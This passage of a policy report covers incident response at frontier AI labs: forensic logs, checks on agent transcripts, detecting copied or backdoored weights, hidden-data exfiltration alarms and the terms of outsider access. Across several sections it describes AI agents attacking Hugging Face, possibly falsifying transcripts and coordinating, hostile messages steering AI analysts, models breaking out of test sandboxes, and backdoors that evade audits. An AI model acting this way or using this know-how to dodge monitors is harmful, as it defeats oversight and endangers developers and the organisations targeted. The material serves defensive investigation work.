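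The best records for this purpose are ones the agents could not change, such as the cloud provider's logs, network records sent to separate storage as they are created, and the logs of any company the agents attacked. These outside records are also a check on the developer, which may not know what its agents are doing. OpenAI, for example, did not know during the attack on Hugging Face.

The team should check the transcripts against the network or cloud logs in both directions. It can pick a random set of actions from the transcripts and look for each one in the logs. A missing match may point to a false entry. It can then pick a random set of network events and look for the agent behind each one, as METR and Redwood did with messages. Neither check works for actions that leave no outside record, such as an agent's reasoning or a calculation inside its sandbox.

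Someone also has to search across the agents' transcripts for signs of coordination. In a reader discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one commenter worried that no single transcript would make coordination obvious, even if the monitoring system sent the right alerts. Investigators could search for identical passages, shared files and actions that several agents took within minutes of each other.

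When there are many agents, the team will need AI tools to do most of the reading. These tools make mistakes, so the team should measure how often. Suppose an AI analyst marks a large set of messages as harmless, and a person checks 300 of them at random and finds no mistakes. The team can then be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the set is wrongly marked. But in a set of 70,000 messages, even 1 per cent would be 700. The team should therefore run targeted searches for serious behaviour, such as the use of stolen passwords, as well as checking at random.

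The evidence could also mislead the AI analyst. Agents write messages to persuade other agents, and an analyst that reads such a message might follow its instructions. The analyst should run without internet access or permission to change the evidence. A person should read the original text behind each important finding before the team relies on it.

### The skills a team needs

A conventional forensic team can already do much of this work. It should have an experienced leader, specialists in memory, disks, networks and cloud accounts, and someone responsible for the custody record.

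The team may need a specialist in clusters of AI chips. Many responders understand containers and rented servers, but fewer will know how a large model is split across hundreds of chips or what a normal training run looks like. A specialist can tell whether a large transfer is a routine backup, whether a job is safe to stop, and which saved weights and settings investigators will need later.

A different specialist should study the agents' behaviour. This person needs to read transcripts critically, design experiments with the model and avoid treating an agent's stated reason as proof of its motive. The team also needs someone who can run AI analysts over a huge amount of text and measure their errors. Conventional forensic firms are least likely to have these skills.

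OpenAI divided the work along similar lines between CrowdStrike and the researchers from METR and Redwood. A single response team would need both forensic and behaviour specialists, and should let them share evidence. A behaviour specialist who found a stolen password in a transcript could ask a forensic colleague to check whether anyone had used it. A forensic specialist who found an unexplained connection could ask which agent had made it and why.

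Even a well-chosen team would need help from the developer's engineers. Where possible, an outside responder should run the searches while an engineer explains the results. If only an engineer can operate a system, the responder should watch and record the session. The engineer may have built the system that failed, or may work closely with someone under suspicion, so the team should check important explanations against the logs or with a second engineer.

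## Establishing whether model weights were copied or altered

The team in the hypothetical case finished without explaining a 40-gigabyte transfer. The developer would want to know whether the transfer contained part of the model, and whether the weights it still has are the ones it trained.

### Evidence of copying

If developers keep weights encrypted in storage, a program that needs them has to read the files and request the decryption key from a key service. A thief also has to send the data somewhere. Investigators therefore look for reads of the weight files, requests for the key, and large transfers out of the network.

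Reading the weight files, requesting the decryption key and sending out a large amount of data can each be innocent. The cluster does the first two when it loads the model, and companies often move large backups. The evidence of copying is much stronger when these events match in timing and data volume. Suppose an account that never normally loads the model reads all the weight files and obtains the key, and an hour later a machine under the intruder's control sends a similar amount of data to an unfamiliar address. Investigators could reasonably conclude that the intruder has a working copy.

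Other combinations support different findings:

| Weight files | Decryption key | Outbound traffic | Reasonable finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder read them all | No request, or the service refused | Transfer about the size of the model | The intruder probably has encrypted files but cannot use them without the key |
| Intruder read them all | Service released it | No large transfer in complete logs | A copy may still be on another machine inside the network |
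| No unusual reads | No unusual requests | Large unexplained transfer | The data may be something else, or may come from a machine that had already loaded the model |
| Logs missing | Logs missing | Logs missing | Theft is neither confirmed nor ruled out |

A machine serving the model has the decrypted weights in memory. Unless its hardware hides that memory, an intruder on that machine can copy the weights without touching the storage or the key service. Investigators therefore need a list of every machine that had the model loaded, and each machine's traffic records. The developer's network records would not show an employee carrying out a drive, and they might not show a copy between two accounts at the same cloud provider, because that traffic might never cross the part of the network that the developer monitors.

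Missing logs cannot prove that no weights were copied out. A log that shows no sign of theft is useful only if it covered the right machines and dates and the intruder could not edit it. The team can test the logging by having the developer copy a harmless file of known size and checking that the expected entries appear. Its report should then state exactly what the logs cover, for example "We found no large transfer from these three machines between 3 and 9 March." The team usually cannot defend a broader claim such as "No weights left the company."

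### How long copying takes

The shortest time in which someone could send a file is:

**time in seconds = size in bits / transfer rate in bits per second**

Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, or about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. Compression reduces the amount of data sent, which shortens these times and means that a transfer smaller than the model does not rule out theft.

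In the invented case, the model is two terabytes and the unexplained transfer is 2 per cent of that, or about 40 gigabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer would have taken a little over five minutes. The team should look for a program that read or created about that much data shortly beforehand.

The same calculation can partly make up for missing logs. If the developer had limited the cluster's outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, no more than 432 gigabytes could have left through that connection in four unlogged days. This works only if the intruder could not change the limit or use another connection.

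An upload limit also gives the developer time to notice a theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, call upload limits one of the most straightforward and effective defences. They credit a recent version of the idea to Greenblatt. Servers that answer the public must send data out, often hundreds of gigabytes a day across a data centre, so their limit cannot be very low. Machines that only store weights serve no customers and could have a much lower limit.

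The extra time is useful only if someone is looking. Brown and colleagues model detection as a fixed 0.1 per cent chance each day. At that rate, a thief who needed 200 days would go unnoticed about 82 per cent of the time. At a daily chance of 1 per cent, this would fall to 13 per cent.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who cannot send a large file might hide pieces of the weights in the model's answers to users. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking for this by rerunning the same prompts on a trusted server. A model picks each word partly at random, based on a starting number called a seed. If both servers use the same seed, they should give nearly the same answer, with small differences because of how the chips do arithmetic.

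In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, this method reduced the information an intruder could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. The minimum time to steal a one-terabyte model from a service that sends about a terabyte a day would rise from about one day to more than 200. The paper gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent in its abstract but 0.01 per cent in its list of contributions. The difference matters because someone has to investigate each alarm.

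Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, improved the alarm by having it add up weak evidence over many answers. They designed it to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1 per cent, however long it runs. The guarantee holds only if the prompts and software stay similar to those used to set up the alarm.

They tested it on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of answers for each attack. When the attacker did not know the seed, the alarm caught every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. It raised no false alarms. The 2025 detector, which they set to sound at the first dangerous token, missed this attack completely and went off on nearly every honest stream.

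Attackers who knew the seed were harder to catch. On one model, the new alarm detected none of their leaks within 250 answers, even at the fastest rate tested, about 0.03 bits per token. Leaking a terabyte at that rate would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400. The method is therefore better at slowing the theft of a whole model than at protecting small secrets. Responders can use it after a breach only if the developer saved the prompts, answers and seeds.

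### Comparing the weights with a trusted record

To find out whether someone altered the weights, the developer should first compare each weight file's current hash with the one it calculated when training finished. This check is reliable only if the developer stored the original hashes where an intruder could not change them.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, describe signed records that list a model's origins, its earlier versions and any later training. The developer signs the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anything has changed since. The signature does not show that the model is safe, and an intruder who steals the private key can sign a false record.

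These checks would catch a swap like the one at Prime Intellect if the company checked the files its servers loaded. They can miss altered weights in a server's memory when the files on disk are correct, or an intruder's changes to the software that runs the model. Developers often make smaller versions of a model to serve it more cheaply. These contain different numbers, so each version needs its own hash.

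Hashes cannot detect tampering that happened before the developer made the reference copy. If an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data in March and the developer hashes the finished model in May, every later check will match. The attacker may not need access to the developer's systems. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher placed malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards. The paper also cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

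The team should establish when the intruder first got in and whether the reference copy was made before then. If it was, matching hashes are very good evidence that nobody altered the files. If it wasn't, the developer needs a copy from before the intrusion or a way to search the model for hidden behaviour.

### Searching for planted behaviour

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. The model otherwise behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it.

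IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, funded a programme on this problem that began in 2020. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), found that looking for statistical oddities in the weights worked best on small models. Working backwards to find the trigger worked better on larger models but took much more computing power. In an October 2024 round on language models, the detectors scored below 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The programme also found that models can develop similar weaknesses on their own, so finding one does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

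Newer methods have done better in narrower tests. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then tests those fragments as possible triggers. Microsoft tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner found 36 of 41 models with backdoors and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent.

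Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. It also depends on the model's outputs revealing the data used to plant the backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a model trained to behave differently when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

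Zeng and colleagues tried to detect a different kind of tampering, in which an attacker edits a few of a model's neurons directly. Their detector examines the weights without a clean copy for comparison. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4 per cent) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7 per cent). All the edited models came from one attack method, so the detector may do worse against others.

The value of a result like this depends on what investigators already know. If other evidence suggests an even chance that someone edited the weights in this way, a positive result would raise the probability to about 90 per cent, and a negative one would lower it to about 9 per cent. If the initial probability were 1 per cent, a positive result would raise it to just 9 per cent.

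The same researchers asked two leading AI models to inspect 114 edited and 103 clean models, with up to two hours for each inspection. GPT-6 Astra identified 73 per cent of the edited models, but gave no verdict on 99 per cent of the clean ones. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged 93 per cent of the clean models to be clean, but reached the same verdict on 41 per cent of the edited ones. A response team could use either to find leads, but should not accept its verdict that a model is clean.

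Error rates can also change when developers train their models differently. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that had produced no false alarms under one set of training conditions. When the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights) was four times lower, the detector wrongly flagged two of six clean models. After a correction, it produced no false alarms and still caught every model with a backdoor in that test. An outside team would need several models to make a similar correction, all known by the developer to be clean and trained in the same way as the suspect model.

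Questioning the model is easier to arrange but unreliable. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it, then had an AI investigator question them. Using ordinary chat, the investigator identified the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time, even though it was allowed ten guesses. The best tool, which generated many varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools that examined the model's internal workings did worse than the best questioning tools. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger one might find more.

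In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit a particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The behaviour had no fixed trigger phrase and appeared about 70 per cent of the time in suitable conversations. Five methods of questioning the models found nothing unless the auditor knew which politician the model favoured. Even then, no method succeeded in more than 17 per cent of attempts.

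An AI monitor that read samples of the training data found the harmful examples, although it became less precise as those examples became rarer. Responders should therefore preserve the training data as well as the weights. Questioning the model may also become less reliable as models improve, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Developers can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes controlled experiments in which simple classifiers detected when a model was about to misbehave, scoring above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Such a classifier could warn a developer without revealing the trigger, but an attacker who knew about it might train the backdoor to avoid it.

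If a team finds a backdoor, the developer should restore a copy of the model from before the tampering if possible. Reese and colleagues say that nobody has solved the problem of completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model. The developer should also review what the altered model did while it was in use, including any code it wrote for the company.

### Recognising a stolen copy

The first good evidence of a theft may be the model turning up somewhere else. A developer can prepare for this by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a particular copy. If each data centre's copy has a different watermark, a recovered copy shows which data centre it was stolen from. The copies will then also have different hashes.

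Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit message, long enough to record when and where the copy was made, across one layer of a model. After they trained the model on another 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3 per cent of the hidden bits had changed, and error correction recovered the whole message. This is encouraging, but a thief might train the model for much longer. Other experiments in the same paper used up to a billion tokens. The researchers did not test the watermark against someone deliberately trying to remove it.

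Investigators need the suspected copy's files to read this kind of watermark. If the thief only offers the model through a website, investigators can look for a fingerprint, a distinctive pattern in the model's answers. A developer could train its model to give an unusual reply to a secret question, then ask the suspect service that question. The question must stay secret until then, because a thief who knew it could block it or retrain the model to answer differently.

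Similar style or mistakes are weaker evidence of copied weights, because distillation (training a model on another model's answers) could reproduce both. A recovered watermark would distinguish theft from distillation, since the watermark is in the weights and not the answers. Finding no watermark or fingerprint doesn't rule out theft, because a thief may have removed it.

### What to do after a confirmed theft

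The developer cannot recall the copy, but it should stop the thief from taking more by closing the route the thief used and replacing every key and password the thief could have reached. If the thief took only encrypted files, the developer should re-encrypt its own copies, including backups, with a new key and then destroy the old key, because the thief could decrypt the stolen files if they later found it.

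The team should also establish what else the thief took, because the weights are harder to use without the software that runs them and the settings that describe the model's design.

The developer should warn the government early, even if it does not yet know who was responsible, because intelligence agencies may notice someone using the model. The warning should describe what the model can do, how much hardware it needs and how confident the team is that the copy works. The developer can also send hashes of the stolen files to cloud providers and model-sharing platforms, although hashes would identify only exact copies.

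The developer then has to revise its risk assessment for the model. The original assessment may have relied on safeguards that the thief can avoid or remove, so the developer should test what the model can do without them. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer could use its own copy to find and report as many as possible before the thief exploits them.

The public service may also become less safe. Someone with the weights can search privately for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, then use those prompts against the developer's own version. The developer may need to add new filters or retire the model sooner than planned.

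A developer should take some of these steps before it has proof. Replacing keys is a minor disruption compared with losing another model, so a developer should do it as soon as theft is a serious possibility. Retiring a model that many customers use is much more disruptive and needs stronger evidence.

### Which checks need access to the model

Responders can do most of this work without ever holding the weights:

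| Task | What responders need | Does the model have to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate copying | Storage, key and network logs | No |
| Check for changed files | Hashes, which the developer can calculate while a responder watches | No |
| Check a signed record | The record, the file hashes and the public key | No |
| Look for edited neurons | A program that reads the weight files on the developer's machines | No |
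| Look for planted training data | Access to the data | No |
| Read a watermark | The suspected copy's files and the secret pattern | No |
| Test for a fingerprint | A way to question the suspected copy | Yes, but only the suspected copy |
| Find triggers or watch internal activity | A program with access to the weights | Yes |
| Question the model about hidden behaviour | A way to send it prompts | Yes |
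| Check answers for hidden data | A trusted server with the saved prompts, answers and seeds | Yes |
| Reassess the model after a theft | A version without its usual safeguards | Yes |

Even when the model has to run, the developer can keep it on its own hardware and let responders choose the tests and see the results. If responders suspect a backdoor, the machine should have no internet connection, working passwords or access to other company systems, because a test might trigger the backdoor.

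## Giving outsiders access to proprietary systems

A breach investigator needs to see material that a developer keeps from outsiders and from many of its own employees. Some of the reasons for refusing access are good. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. A visitor could also leak something by accident or connect an infected laptop.

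In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside groups would work inside the companies. These groups assess the risks of AI models and do not respond to breaches, but they had to negotiate over many of the same secrets as breach responders would.

### Terms that developers have accepted

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Other evaluators get less access, and those in Anthropic's lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

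OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, describes six weeks of access to a few models, selected internal tests and many transcripts. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It says this is not the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September.

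A response team would need broader access for a shorter time. If a developer takes a week to answer the team, the logs may be gone, whereas the same delay by OpenAI would only make a Transluce experiment start late. A contract for responders should therefore grant access to the main logs from the start and give the developer an hour or two to object to any further access.

### Seven kinds of secret

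Each secret needs its own arrangement, and each arrangement makes the investigation harder in some way:

| Secret | Workable access | Cost to the investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer runs agreed programs on the files while a responder watches | New tests have to wait for approval |
| Training methods | Responders read code and data on company machines | They cannot show the material to a colleague elsewhere |
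| Computing quantities | Responders see exact figures but publish percentages or ranges | Readers cannot check the calculations |
| Unreleased models | Responders send prompts to an isolated copy | The developer can see every test |
| Raw model reasoning | Responders read all of it on site and quote a limited amount | Paraphrases lose tone and detail |
| Customer data | Searches return counts and coded account names, and an employee opens selected records | An attack may be hidden in a record that nobody opens |
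| Security design | A few vetted responders study it and publish after repairs | The public waits longer |

Investigators sometimes need evidence that the developer keeps secret. For example, they need to know the size of the weight files to assess a suspicious transfer, but that size reveals something about the model's design. The developer could let them read it on a company screen and publish only a ratio, such as "the transfer was 2 per cent of the model's size".

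Developers guard raw reasoning because a rival could train a model on it, but they have shared it remotely. For its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning over an ordinary software connection, under a confidentiality agreement and on the condition that OpenAI's legal and communications staff approve the published text. A team that reads the reasoning on site and takes none of it away would have a good argument against such a broad veto.

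METR can assess most of Anthropic's risks without customer data, but a response team would often need some, because the intruder may have targeted a customer's files or used a stolen customer account. Replacing account names with codes would let responders follow one account through the logs without knowing whose it was.

Developers have already let outsiders study parts of their security. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, and employees of METR and Redwood later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses, according to METR. A company that allows such access under normal conditions has less reason to refuse it during a breach.

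### Rules for visitors

Read-only access lets responders search the logs without changing them, which protects the evidence and the company. It doesn't help with systems that kept no records. Where a mistake could do serious damage, an employee can escort the responder or type the commands. The escort will learn what the team suspects, so if an insider may be involved, the escort should come from another department.

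Supplying data on request is the easiest method for the developer but the worst for the investigation, as METR and Redwood found at OpenAI. If a developer insists on it, the team needs an independent record to check the developer's selection of data against.

The developer should log what the responders do, in case someone later accuses them of leaking or deleting a file. The log also shows what they are investigating, so the managers of the affected systems should not be able to read it during the investigation. A board committee could hold it instead.

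Responders should leave the evidence on the premises and take away only notes that the developer has checked for secrets. The developer should complete this check by a set deadline and should not use it to edit the team's opinions. Responders will also need to be able to re-examine the evidence while they write the report.

OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who will work on site, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

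Such a rule is harder to apply. Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report that Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, turned down an offer from OpenAI to discuss a purchase worth more than $5 billion.

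Vetting also takes time, so a developer could approve a list of responders each year and later object only to a new conflict of interest or security concern. If it could reject anyone for any reason, it could keep out the investigators it feared most.

### Responders as a security risk

Hackers attack security companies because one break-in can give them access to many clients. In December 2024 the US Treasury disclosed that hackers had reached its employees' computers with a key stolen from BeyondTrust, which supplied its remote-support software. A year earlier, hackers had entered the customer-support system of Okta, a company that manages logins. Customers had uploaded diagnostic files there, very similar to those a response team collects. Some contained live session tokens, which let the hackers into customers' accounts without a password.

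Responders can also be criminals. In December 2025, a former incident response manager at the security company Sygnia and a former ransomware negotiator pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to extort companies with ransomware. Background checks can miss such people, which is a good reason to limit what any one responder can access.

A contractor's access has already helped outsiders use Claude Mythos Preview. Attackers also stole one of METR's keys to public AI models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. In May 2026, attackers targeted METR's public systems in a sustained campaign, which METR learned about from a tip-off.

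METR believes that the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. Its security consultant checked its findings on the stolen key, and METR (2026) then tightened its rules on keeping credentials on outside devices. Its protections for developers' secrets are also sensible. METR (2026) says that most of its services accept logins only from approved devices and that researchers can see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. A new response team should expect similar attacks and would need protections at least as strong.

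A supplier can also cause harm by mistake. Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models, ran tests that were meant to be offline, but OpenAI says a configuration error let the models reach the public internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude got into the systems of three real organisations while using a third party's test environment. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner (quoted in Willison, 2026).

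Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly involved the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic describe, the models got out, rather than anyone using the vendor to break in. Still, a vendor that serves several developers can repeat the same mistake at each of them.

If a team that visited every major developer kept its case files in one office, a single burglary or hack could expose the whole industry's defences. Each developer should therefore supply and keep the laptops the team uses, as OpenAI will do for Transluce. The team's accounts should expire at the end of each visit, and the developer should inspect any software before the team installs it.

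The team's own office would then hold mainly indicators from past attacks. Responders could not look up how another developer had built its network, though they would remember some of it, so the team would lose some of the experience that makes a travelling team useful. If there are enough specialists, the team should send different people to each rival company. If the team suffers a breach, it should have to tell every developer it has visited.

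### Software that only employees understand

A responder with permission to open every log may still not know what the entries mean. METR wants outside researchers to have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Depending on the assessment, OpenAI offers its assessors some source code, technical documents and discussions with engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

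The limits on those discussions would cause problems in a breach. Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, can speak freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If someone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that outsiders can't read the company's internal Slack and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

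The first person to notice an intrusion may be an engineer who was not listed as a contact. Slack may contain the best hour-by-hour account of what staff saw and did. A response team should therefore be able to approach anyone who works on the affected systems and search the relevant channels for the relevant dates.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, according to terms that Mowshowitz quotes. This check is reasonable for a published report, but during a breach, responders have to act on an engineer's remark at once and confirm it afterwards.

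Some employees may be afraid to help responders. OpenAI dismissed three people in autumn 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, a developer should tell its staff in writing, on the first day of an investigation, what they may discuss with responders.

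The developer can do some of the explaining before an incident. It could give responders a map of its systems and a guide to its custom logs, then run a practice investigation once a year. Each practice should include finding out which parts of the systems have changed since the previous one.

### Clusters in other companies' buildings

"On site" may mean several places with different owners. In Abilene, Texas, for example, OpenAI uses a computing service that Oracle runs in a data centre Crusoe developed. A response team might have to send people to both OpenAI's offices and Abilene, and deal with Oracle's engineers somewhere else.

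A developer that uses a cloud provider can give a response team only the rights it has itself. Large cloud providers generally keep customers out of their data centres, partly because the same buildings hold other customers' machines. The developer, the provider and the response team would therefore need a three-way agreement, made before a breach, on who can enter, who can disconnect a machine, and how quickly the provider must save its logs.

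The provider's technicians could do the physical work, such as removing a drive, while a responder watches in person or by video. This protects other customers, but the responders then depend on people who may have caused the problem. Some providers also have a commercial interest. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have invested in frontier developers, rent machines to them and build their own models. Helping with the investigation should not give these providers access to a developer's secrets.

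The team should insist on going to the cluster itself if it has no outside connection or if someone may have tampered with the hardware.

### Memory that investigators cannot read

Confidential computing encrypts a machine's memory while programs are running. The processor holds the keys, so a cloud provider or an intruder who controls the rest of the machine cannot read that memory. This could make stealing weights from a running server much harder. *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing as the fourth most important way to improve AI security.

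The same protection blocks a standard forensic method. If a provider copies a protected machine's memory from outside, investigators get encrypted data they cannot use. An intruder who exploits a flaw in a program inside the protected area can read that program's data, and the encryption then hides the intruder's tools from investigators.

Manufacturers provide debugging modes, but the operator generally has to enable one when the protected machine starts. Restarting the machine to enable debugging would destroy the memory the team wanted to examine.

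Developers have to put a collection tool inside the protected area before a breach. The tool could copy selected memory to an encrypted file when two authorised people approve, one from the developer and one from the response team. It would give an intruder something new to attack, so it should be small and stay off until needed. A simpler option is to send logs out of the protected area continuously, though logs contain far less information than memory.

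Confidential computing also produces useful evidence. Before a machine receives the key to the weights, its processor can sign a statement identifying the software it started, a step called attestation. Saved statements would show which machines were able to decrypt the model and whether each one started with the approved software, but not whether an intruder took over that software later.

Physical access is dangerous even when a machine's memory is encrypted. In 2025 academic researchers extracted secrets from protected machines by placing equipment that cost less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory. Escorting outsiders in the server room is therefore a reasonable precaution.

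### Clearances, secret intelligence and foreign responders

A government may know that a certain address belongs to a foreign intelligence service but keep this classified to protect its source, so the developer would not know to look for it. *AI Security Priorities* lists work that still needs doing, including sharing classified threat intelligence with AI developers and vetting people for access to sensitive AI capabilities. No publicly known programme grants security clearances to an outside response team for AI developers.

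In the United States, a government agency or a cleared company has to sponsor anyone seeking a security clearance, and the investigation often takes months. A team that wanted cleared members would have to arrange this long before a breach. Those members would also need a government reason to see a particular piece of intelligence, because a clearance alone does not entitle anyone to it.

Even a cleared responder could not type a secret address into the developer's search tool, because the developer's staff might see it. The government could declassify the address without explaining where it came from, or hide a few sensitive addresses in a list of several hundred ordinary ones. From 2013, the Department of Homeland Security instead gave classified indicators to approved companies, which used them to protect customers without showing customers the indicators.

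If a classified indicator matches, the developer may learn only that it should rebuild certain machines. It should usually do so, even though it cannot check the reasoning. If the government permits it, the team's report should say that part of a conclusion rests on classified evidence.

Export rules affect who can join the team. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt. The rules cover some technical information about advanced chips, which responders might see while investigating a cluster. Logging in from abroad can also count as an export.

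US export rules for model weights have changed quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Other technology controls remained, and a later government could restrict weights again. A team with foreign members should check the current rules and obtain any licences it needs in advance, or it may have to exclude a specialist during an emergency.

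### What a report can leave out

A public report should not explain how to exploit a flaw that still exists, identify customers, or include passwords. It can usually omit training methods and exact computing quantities too, but embarrassment is not a good reason to remove something. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers.

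*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix the problems they find before publication. This delay should have a fixed limit. Google's team for finding software flaws normally allows 90 days. A developer that needed longer could ask to withhold only the paragraph about the unrepaired flaw.

Transluce's agreement contains a broader restriction, which bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar rule would have removed most of the substance from the report on the Hugging Face attack, since about 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model. A response team should refuse such a term, because it can describe what a model did without naming the model or explaining how the developer trained it.

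Readers can judge a redaction better when the report explains it. In a review of OpenAI's methods, METR (2025) disclosed that it had made one material edit at the company's request. It had removed a reference to an earlier draft of a paper because OpenAI considered such drafts confidential, and it said the edit did not change its conclusions. A breach report could include a similar explanation, such as "We removed two paragraphs about the key service because the flaw has not been fixed. They support our finding that the intruder obtained the key."

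Sometimes explaining a cut in a report would reveal the secret it protects. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and OpenAI tried to agree on wording for each cut, and METR put paraphrased reasoning in curly brackets so readers could tell it from the agents' own words. The statement on the report's cover was there to warn readers of any important cut the two could not agree how to describe. The parties have to agree on the right to print such a warning before the investigation starts, when neither knows what the team will find.

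Someone outside the company's management should also read the full version. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR (2026) saw the original version of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed, among other things, the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. A group other than the investigators could do the same for a breach report, which would be a better check than asking the investigators to vouch for redactions they had negotiated themselves.

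## Liability, legal privilege and the use of findings against the developer

People who sue the developer may still obtain a paragraph that was cut from a public report. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. When a breached company calls in incident responders, they write a forensic report on the breach. Plaintiffs in a data breach case usually want this report because it explains what went wrong and who knew about it.

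### When the report reaches the plaintiffs

Two kinds of legal privilege might protect a forensic report. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and can extend to an expert whom a lawyer needs in order to understand the facts. Work-product protection covers documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the facts themselves, so plaintiffs can still obtain the logs and question employees under oath.

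Capital One already had the security company Mandiant under contract when an intruder got into the bank's systems in 2019. After discovering the breach, the bank, Mandiant and an outside law firm signed a new agreement, according to Hunton's *Forensic report deemed not privileged*. The new agreement described nearly the same work as the earlier contracts. Mandiant gave its report to the lawyers first, but the report later went to numerous employees, the board, four federal regulators and the bank's auditor, according to Mondaq's *Federal court compels production of data breach forensic investigation report*.

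Capital One had to show that the report would have been substantially different without the prospect of litigation. It could not, so the court ordered it to give the report to the plaintiffs. A second judge upheld the order in June 2020, according to Willkie.

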